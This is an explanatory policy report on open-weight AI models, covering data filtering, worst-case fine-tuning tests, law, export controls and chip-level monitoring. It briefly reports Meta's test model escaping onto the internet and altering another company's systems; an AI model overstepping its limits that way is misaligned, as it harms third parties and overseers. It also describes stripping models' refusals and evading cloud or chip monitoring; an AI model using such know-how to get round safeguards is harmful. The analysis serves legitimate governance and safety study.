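An attacker could probably make up some of the difference by trying more often. If the three attempts were independent, the results would imply a success rate of about 54% per attempt without the cuts and 43% with them. A fourth attempt would then raise the released model's overall success rate to 89%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some tasks are much harder than others.

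An attacker could also use V4.1-Flash, which did slightly better than the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. Moonshot's restraint kept its model from becoming the better of these two open models for this kind of hacking, but attackers still had an equally good alternative.

No one appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points, and public accounts don't explain how much material Moonshot removed or how it chose what to remove. Anyone with enough hardware could run such a test on the published weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has announced support for running the model on its own AI systems, so users don't necessarily need American chips.

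The skill would probably come back fairly easily. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so the cuts came after K3 had learned whatever its original data contained about computer security. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of pre-training. Someone retraining K3.1 Pro would also start from a model that solves 81% of the tasks. They would still need good security exercises and a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning, but a company, a state or perhaps a well-funded criminal group could manage that. According to Anthropic, Zhipu has already built such exercises from public records of software flaws.

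### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

A rare fact appears in few documents, so a filter may be able to remove all of them from the training data. If it removes all 200 papers that describe a laboratory procedure, for example, the model can learn only part of that procedure from the rest of biology. The filter can also remove many harmless papers by mistake without doing much damage, because the model can learn ordinary biology from the papers that remain.

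Hacking has no such boundary. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, work out what the program does in unusual conditions, and keep testing until something works, which is also how a programmer fixes a bug. Removing all the text and exercises that teach these skills would ruin the model for the coding work its customers pay for. Moonshot's result fits this explanation, since a model that kept only the general coding tasks still solved four-fifths of the exploit tests.

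Filtering also seems to work poorly on general habits, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic and harmful text from the training data. After safety training, some of the filtered models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model can pick up a general tendency without precise knowledge, and may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If so, that would explain why filtering worked on specialist biology but failed on toxicity.

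Even to keep facts out of a model, a filter has to remove nearly all the text that contains them. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but did not do this for its closed model o4-mini. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the two models after removing their refusals and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. If 200 papers describe a procedure, halving them still leaves 100. The researchers suggest, as one reassuring interpretation, that an attacker may gain little by giving gpt-oss the missing half.

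### Testing the worst case before release

Testing only the version a developer plans to publish can badly underestimate the danger, because others will retrain the model. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it tried in the Wallace study to measure how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. The researchers assumed the attacker had technical experts, specialist data and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but could not train such a model from scratch.

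They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. They trained the biology version on specialist questions while it used a web browser, and the hacking version on security competition puzzles.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests by the biosecurity non-profit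 SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than an open DeepSeek model with a web browser. It was worse than o3 at hacking.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High level. OpenAI also found that other open models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and it went ahead with the release.

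OpenAI compared a retrained gpt-oss with other open models that it hadn't retrained, so it probably underestimated what attackers could get from the others and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss would add. But the test covered only the methods and tools of August 2025. Anyone can still retrain gpt-oss with whatever works better now, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than the test suggested.

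Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its model against a baseline that changes over time. If a developer may publish anything only slightly more dangerous than existing open models, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and many small steps can add up to a large increase in danger. Moonshot's aim of staying behind the best closed models has a similar problem, because those models keep improving. A fixed limit, such as meaningful help for a novice, avoids this problem, and OpenAI's test included one.

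Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Moonshot's comparison for K3.1 Pro is more informative than most, but it measured the effect of removing data, not how much of the lost skill an attacker could train back, as a worst-case test would.

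Outsiders can't run that test through an ordinary account, because they need the weights or a fine-tuning service. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro only through its own apps and servers for 12 days before it published the weights. If it had given an evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute access to the weights during that time, the evaluator could have retrained the model on security tasks and reported the result while Moonshot could still have kept the weights private.

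## Can the law restrict weights that are published?

A government can stop developers in its own territory from publishing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, it can still order websites and cloud companies under its jurisdiction to drop the model, and it can forbid businesses to use it. But everyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep it. Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so China has more power over their publication than the United States does. The US government has so far mainly restricted what its own agencies may use.

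### Four targets for a rule

People who propose to "ban" an open-weight model can mean different things. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends mostly on who the rule applies to.

| Target | Whom the United States could reach | Who is beyond its direct reach | Copies that would remain |
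| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to publish | American developers, such as Meta and Amazon | Chinese developers | None if the rule applies before release |
| Download sites | American sites, such as Hugging Face | Chinese sites and file-sharing networks | Everything already downloaded |
| Companies that host the model | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller American hosts | Hosts in China and elsewhere | Copies that users run themselves |
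| Users | Businesses and public bodies in the United States | Foreign users and anyone who hides the use | Copies that nobody declares |

Only a rule on publication can prevent copies from spreading at all, and it has to take effect before the upload. Afterwards, a government can fine the developer, but a fine doesn't delete anything. Washington has no direct power over Moonshot or Z.ai. Beijing certainly does, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

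MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the other rules would be easier to enforce than critics claim, because most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or use them on a big cloud company's servers, and American law covers both. This is true of ordinary businesses, but a determined attacker could download the same file from a Chinese site in a few hours. An American site would also have to decide what to do about modified versions, and Hugging Face has more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

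A hosting ban would matter most for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Users could still rent servers and load their own copy, but they would usually pay far more per token than customers who share a hosted copy. Preventing this too would require cloud companies to check what their customers run.

Rules on users work best against organisations that have lawyers and auditors. Even these organisations may not know which model they are using, since a supplier can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

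### How US export law treats a published file

The US Export Administration Regulations generally don't cover technology or software that has been "published", whoever downloads it. Technology or software counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. The Commerce Department can narrow this exemption, and has done so for files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun, which remain controlled even when someone posts them online.

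The Biden administration chose not to restrict the export of published weights. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one. The Commerce Department said the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. Oddly, a company would have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign data centre but not to publish them.

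The Trump administration rescinded the export rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, as Cheung and Wang (2026) recount in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. They conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights, and they quote Chinese legal scholars who reached a similar view about open weights. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because Congress can still legislate on hosting and government purchases. Khawam (2026) argues more narrowly in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

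### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and makes it especially hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for protecting weights is weaker, since nobody can learn what the developer meant by reading a trillion numbers. However, researchers do study weights and publish modified versions to demonstrate their findings.

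Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech, but treated the order as aimed at the program's function.

The closest precedent for a rule on distributors is probably *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court upheld a law that penalised app stores and hosting companies for distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The law didn't punish users. But the Court relied on the government's concern that the app was collecting data about Americans. A downloaded model running on an American server doesn't have to send anything to China, so the government would need a different justification, such as the danger of what the model can do.

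Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, however the courts rule. These could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case that required censors to decide quickly, courts to review the decision promptly, and the government to prove its case. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's hosted models took effect immediately, without a hearing. A similar order against publishing weights would probably fail the *Freedman* requirements.

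### The case for open release

Open weights let many companies sell the same model, as happened with Kimi K3, so none can charge much more than the others. The market for closed models is far more concentrated. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for about 88% of the AI use that US enterprises build into their products through developer interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models, but the concentration is still a concern for customers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open models would favour closed developers at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

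Running a model privately also protects information. A hospital can summarise patients' records on its own machines, so no outside company keeps the requests. Running it privately also prevents a provider or government from switching the model off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

Much safety research depends on having the weights. *Deep Ignorance* could retrain models for thousands of steps and publish them for others to attack. An outsider with an ordinary account can't do either with a closed model and has to trust the provider's description of its safeguards.

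The benefit of open weights may be greatest for countries that can't afford to train a leading model. Without open weights, such a country would have to rent a model from a foreign company, on terms that the company or its government could change. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of those disclose their method. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and four do both, so more than half of the 40 rely at least partly on open weights. Singapore's national programme, for example, built a recent model on Qwen.

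Restricting one source of a capability may also do little to limit access to it. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether blocking access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere. If an attacker can already download an equally good model, stopping another release mostly harms honest users.

### The case for limits

Published weights can't be recalled, and users can remove their safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, explains why the usual argument for open-source software doesn't apply to published models. When outsiders find a flaw in ordinary software, its developers can release a fix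 that makes users safer, but no fix can remove a dangerous ability from copies that attackers already have.

Attackers appear to be using open models already. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The model's developer had no account to suspend, though the attack might have succeeded without the model.

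Biology could be worse, because defence may take far longer than attack. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in July that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked, so the test is better evidence that the model doesn't refuse such requests than that it can help carry them out.

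Imperfect enforcement can still reduce harm. MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models to gun laws, which make guns harder to get even though some criminals evade them. Many would-be attackers have little skill or patience, and removing a model from the main websites and hosts would stop some of them. The argument that similar models are already available also doesn't apply to the first published model with a new dangerous ability.

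A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose testing delays a release and costs users B in lost benefits. The delay is worth it if

p × q × f × C > B

where p is the chance that the model would otherwise contribute to a disaster, C is the cost of that disaster, q is the chance that testing reveals the danger in time, and f is the share of the harm that attackers couldn't have caused with other models. Supporters of open release usually think f is small. Supporters of limits think C is enormous, at least for biology. Both can be right about different models. When a model merely matches what people can already download, f is close to zero and a delay achieves little. For the first open model that could help a novice make a pandemic virus, f could be close to one.

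This favours testing the strongest models before publication and exempting the rest. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar, in which the degree of openness depends on a risk assessment and on how well the developer has shown the model to be safe. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. He adds that testing would have to be global to work.

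According to MacCarthy, the American review of new models apparently exempts open weights. Meta's case shows why that makes little sense. During security testing, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would have exempted it from review. The government has not published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers as still unknown.

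### The 2026 dispute in Washington

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July turned the question of restricting published weights into a political fight. American officials worried that attackers anywhere could misuse Chinese models, and that American companies would come to depend on them. These worries call for different rules. Banning American companies from using the models would address dependence, but Amodei points out that it would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

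Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations opposed broad restrictions in an open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and many military systems. The signatories have commercial reasons to like open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out servers. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points on competition and customers' control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also denied that Anthropic, which sells closed models, had ever sought a ban.

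The main proposals had reached different stages by early December:

| Measure | Latest known position |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on use by American companies | Under discussion in July, not adopted |
| Entity List or financial sanctions for Moonshot and others over distillation | No Entity List action by mid-October |
| Executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models | Reportedly under consideration in the summer |
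| Limits on government purchases and systems | In force for some federal and state systems |
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it, so a listing would affect published weights less than people often assume. Zhipu (Z.ai) is already on the List, and people in the United States can still download GLM-5.3. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) overstates this effect when it describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a company's technology.

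Full financial sanctions would have more effect, at least on hosts. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets, American companies probably couldn't sign that agreement, so they would have to drop the model or break the licence. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful. One obstacle is that sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which might include a file that anyone can download.

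Every restriction Congress had passed by September worked through the government's own purchasing, according to Sharma. The annual defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. These rules are easy to enforce because the government controls what it buys, but they don't affect private use.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) illustrates the scale of private use. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimates that replacing one built into a larger system could take six months. Both companies say they have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so cutting off payments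 wouldn't affect them.

The House committees published these findings on 20 November and compared the situation to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove. Sharma reports that Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for the removal and that approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. The comparison is more useful as a warning about the cost of switching than as a guide to enforcement, because inspectors can find a radio on a tower but can't find every copy of a file of weights.

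*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would help with renamed models if suppliers filled it in honestly.

The administration seems to prefer even lighter measures. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies like Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

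Another approach is to offer companies a better alternative. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Amazon's Ergo is one American option, though at release it trailed the best closed models by more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

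### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates developers' decisions to put models on the European market, which includes publishing weights there. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active weights, would exceed that threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly half as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

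The developer of a model with systemic risk has to:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it
- test the model, including with simulated attacks
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its infrastructure against intruders

These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Under the Act's original timetable, developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't retrieve weights from users' own machines.

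The rules also leave a gap after weights are published. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it would generally not take on a provider's duties, though they may break other laws. The original developer therefore has to plan for such changes before release.

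### Beijing's decision

Chinese developers have good reasons to publish their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing them lets other companies provide the servers, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models. It also reassures foreign customers. Cheung and Wang quote a Zhipu product director as saying that Americans wouldn't accept hosted access from a Chinese company.

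The Chinese government has supported open-source AI but hasn't promised to keep doing so. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster sees a tension between these aims that Beijing hasn't resolved. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead to a clampdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely.

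Some Chinese scholars want separate rules for different levels of risk. At a meeting organised by China's highest court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers generally couldn't publish technology central to national security. In July, according to CNAS (2026), the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as barring public release.

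On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or developer interfaces. They would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

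The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that China can't recall published weights either. Its effect on future models depends on whether a first upload counts as an export and how easily the ministry grants the simplified licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft came out.

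If Beijing did refuse a licence, that would do more to stop a new model from spreading than any American rule on downloads could. It would also show that open weights give other countries only limited independence. Sharma argues that these countries depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. A ministry in Malaysia could keep running K3.1 Pro for as long as it liked, but the model would fall further behind newer ones every month.

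## Can control of chips and cloud computing limit who runs a model?

Controlling chips can limit how many copies of a model a company or state runs, but it can hardly stop a small group from running one. A single server can hold the largest open-weight models, while the rules on chips and cloud computing mostly apply to hundreds of processors at a time. Engineers have proposed chips that prove where they are or stop working without a licence. These features could restrict smaller users too, but most of them don't exist yet, and chips without them will stay in use for years.

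### Why arithmetic speed is a poor measure

American export rules mainly rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

TPP is a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training. It says much less about inference, which often has to wait for memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can fetch each second, therefore limits the speed for a single user:

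tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to fall below the limits then in force. It has 15% of the H100's TPP, but more memory and more bandwidth. The active weights of Amazon's Ergo take up about 27.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so the formula gives a maximum of 1,160 tokens a second for one user on eight H20s, and 975 on eight H100s. Real speeds are far lower, but a rule based on TPP would still rank the H100 above the H20, even though the H20 is better for this job. The H100 is better at reading long prompts and serving many users at once, where arithmetic matters more.

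The links between chips also matter, because a large model has to be split across several chips that exchange intermediate results many times for each token. Training needs fast links among thousands of chips, but running one copy of the model needs them only within a server or a small cluster.

The US government has partly adjusted its export rules to account for memory bandwidth, which helps chips run models. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20 because of the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell such chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. A rule of January 2026 then set limits on both total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Chips below those limits, including the H200, became eligible for case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, according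 to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). Among the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of each product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users. Any H200s that China receives under this rule will be very good at running models.

### The rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from somebody else. The Commerce Department's export agency, BIS, had treated such rentals as outside export controls since 2009, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

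A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November, restricts these rentals by controlling the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere outside the United States will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

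Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. The B200s would fit in 42 eight-chip servers. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 333 B200s running Kimi K3.1 Pro could support at most about 30,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

Several provisions make the rule harder to evade. BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources and work as one system. Someone who puts chips to a new use or moves them within a country may also need a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. The rule still covers American chips that are built into a foreign server. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports.

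The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Suppliers reacted quickly to the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same research, $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of those contracts may resume under licences, so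 the loss of computing power may not all be permanent.

### What the rule leaves out

The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to stop companies in these countries from training advanced models on American chips. But the threshold is based on computing power regardless of use, so a company that rents 1,000 B200s to run a chatbot faces the same limit as one that trains on them. The only type of use exempted is commercial recommendation systems, such as those that recommend products in an online shop.

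Inference is still easier to keep below the threshold. The chips in a training run have to coordinate constantly, so dividing the run among ten distant sites is slow and difficult. Requests to a finished model are independent of each other, so ten sites with 300 B200s each can serve nearly as many users as one site with 3,000. The provision on linked data centres would cover this if the sites balanced their work as one system. It is less clear whether it would apply if a company bought service from ten unconnected suppliers. This may be one reason SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers could shift to training at home and running their models abroad.

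Because Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights, a Singaporean company can also download it and sell access to customers in Europe without supplying computing power to Moonshot. The rule doesn't prevent this because it restricts only Chinese companies' access to chips.

The rule doesn't clearly cover data centres inside the United States either, since chips sold and used there have not been exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Chips such as the H20 also seem to fall outside the rule, although other restrictions may apply.

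Congress was considering stricter controls in early December. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January by 369 votes to 22, would let BIS control remote use of chips directly instead of through chip sales. This power could in principle apply to a single server, but in practice it would depend on cloud companies recognising the customer. Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act among upcoming legislation, alongside the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that lawmakers were also considering new chip controls for the annual defence bill.

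### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies start identity checks with a name, a payment method and company records. Under the November rule, data centres must also look for direct or indirect ownership by someone in an embargoed country. That may be difficult if the customer is a new company in a third country that has a local director and is owned by an investment fund.

The provider also sees how many chips the customer rents and for how long, how much power the chips draw, and how much data passes between machines. It normally doesn't see which model the customer is running or what is in the prompts. Contracts often forbid the provider from looking, and customers can encrypt their data.

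A large training run is recognizable from the outside. Thousands of chips work at nearly full power for weeks, exchange data in a regular rhythm, and periodically save enormous files in case something fails. Inference may use one server. Its load rises and falls with demand, and little data passes between servers. Judged by these outside signs, a criminal group's hacking agent looks much like an insurance company's document reader.

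A cloud provider could scan stored files for the fingerprints of known models. A fingerprint (or hash) is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes completely if even one weight changes. Rounding the weights differently, fine-tuning the model, or encrypting the file would therefore defeat the scan.

Large users can also split their rentals. Forty-two customers who each rent one eight-chip B200 server together exceed the November threshold, but each looks like a small business. To notice the pattern, providers would have to share customer information with competitors, which many would hesitate to do.

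Large payments are harder to disguise. At the November rental price, 1,000 such servers would cost about $76,000 an hour, or $56 million a month. Banks and cloud companies have a fair chance of noticing a group of unknown companies spending that much, but almost no chance of picking out one server at $76 an hour.

### Can the chip enforce the rule?

If a cloud company can't tell what its customers are doing, perhaps the chips could report it. Three mechanisms would each handle a different part of this reporting.

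A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A trusted server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur can reply to a server in Singapore that fast. The round trip from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem further away, but not closer.

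Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for exported AI chips. Such checks would help against smuggling but would not prevent remote use, because a chip in Malaysia would pass even if everyone using it were in Beijing.

Attestation is a way for a chip to prove what software it is running:

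1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. An inspector sends a random number, so that the operator can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with its secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list.

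Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already offer attestation, which lets customers check that a server is safe for their data. Using attestation to control which models run is harder because someone has to list the banned or permitted models. A list of banned models is easy to evade by changing one weight. A list of permitted models would prevent this, but it would also require every researcher and business to get approval before running a modified model.

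The same technology can also make monitoring harder. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read. Customers use enclaves to hide their data from the cloud company, which then can't inspect a suspicious workload.

Chips that enforce licences would give a regulator more control. The regulator would sign a licence allowing a particular chip to work until a certain date or for a certain number of operations. A guard circuit on the chip would check the signature and count down, and the chip would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that this could work without an internet connection, because staff could deliver new licences by hand.

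FlexHEG is an ambitious proposal to put a guard processor and an AI chip together in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Governments could later update the rules that the guard processor enforces, and a group of states could share control of them. FlexHEG's designers accept that early versions may have to choose between strong security and support for complicated rules.

Related research is more advanced but still far from controlling a frontier model. A prototype called TALOS can detect unauthorised copying of a program that runs in an enclave. Another, Keyfort, can move an enclave between machines in 0.7 seconds, but its test enclaves held at most 16 kilobytes of data, and Kimi K3's weights take up about 100 million times as much.

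An attacker could try to extract a chip's secret key, disable the guard circuit or steal the regulator's signing key. A state that has the chips in its own laboratory can take as long as it likes and destroy many of them in the attempt. Stealing the signing key might be worse for honest users, because the thief could perhaps shut down other countries' chips. Foreign buyers already worry about such control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied.

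### The case for governed access

*The Open-Weight Paradox* gives the fullest argument for accepting these difficulties. It argues that restricting open weights without offering an alternative pushes users towards smuggled chips, foreign hosts and services that nobody audits. Many countries would have to rely on foreign hosts. Research cited in the paper found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. If the chips enforced the rules, developers could share weights widely while governments kept some control over how people ran them.

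The paper proposes three initial rules. Chips would record training runs above a set size. The most capable models would run only as approved copies on attested hardware. Chips would also have to check in periodically, and a chip that missed a check would lose some of its capabilities rather than shut down immediately. Regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN could run the checks, so that the US government didn't control everyone's computers.

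The paper's evidence that restrictions displace demand is suggestive but not decisive. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up. This shows that controls create a black market, but not that the black market is as large as the legal trade would have been. The paper also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Those tools were public services, so their use is weak evidence of who would run a dangerous model in secret.

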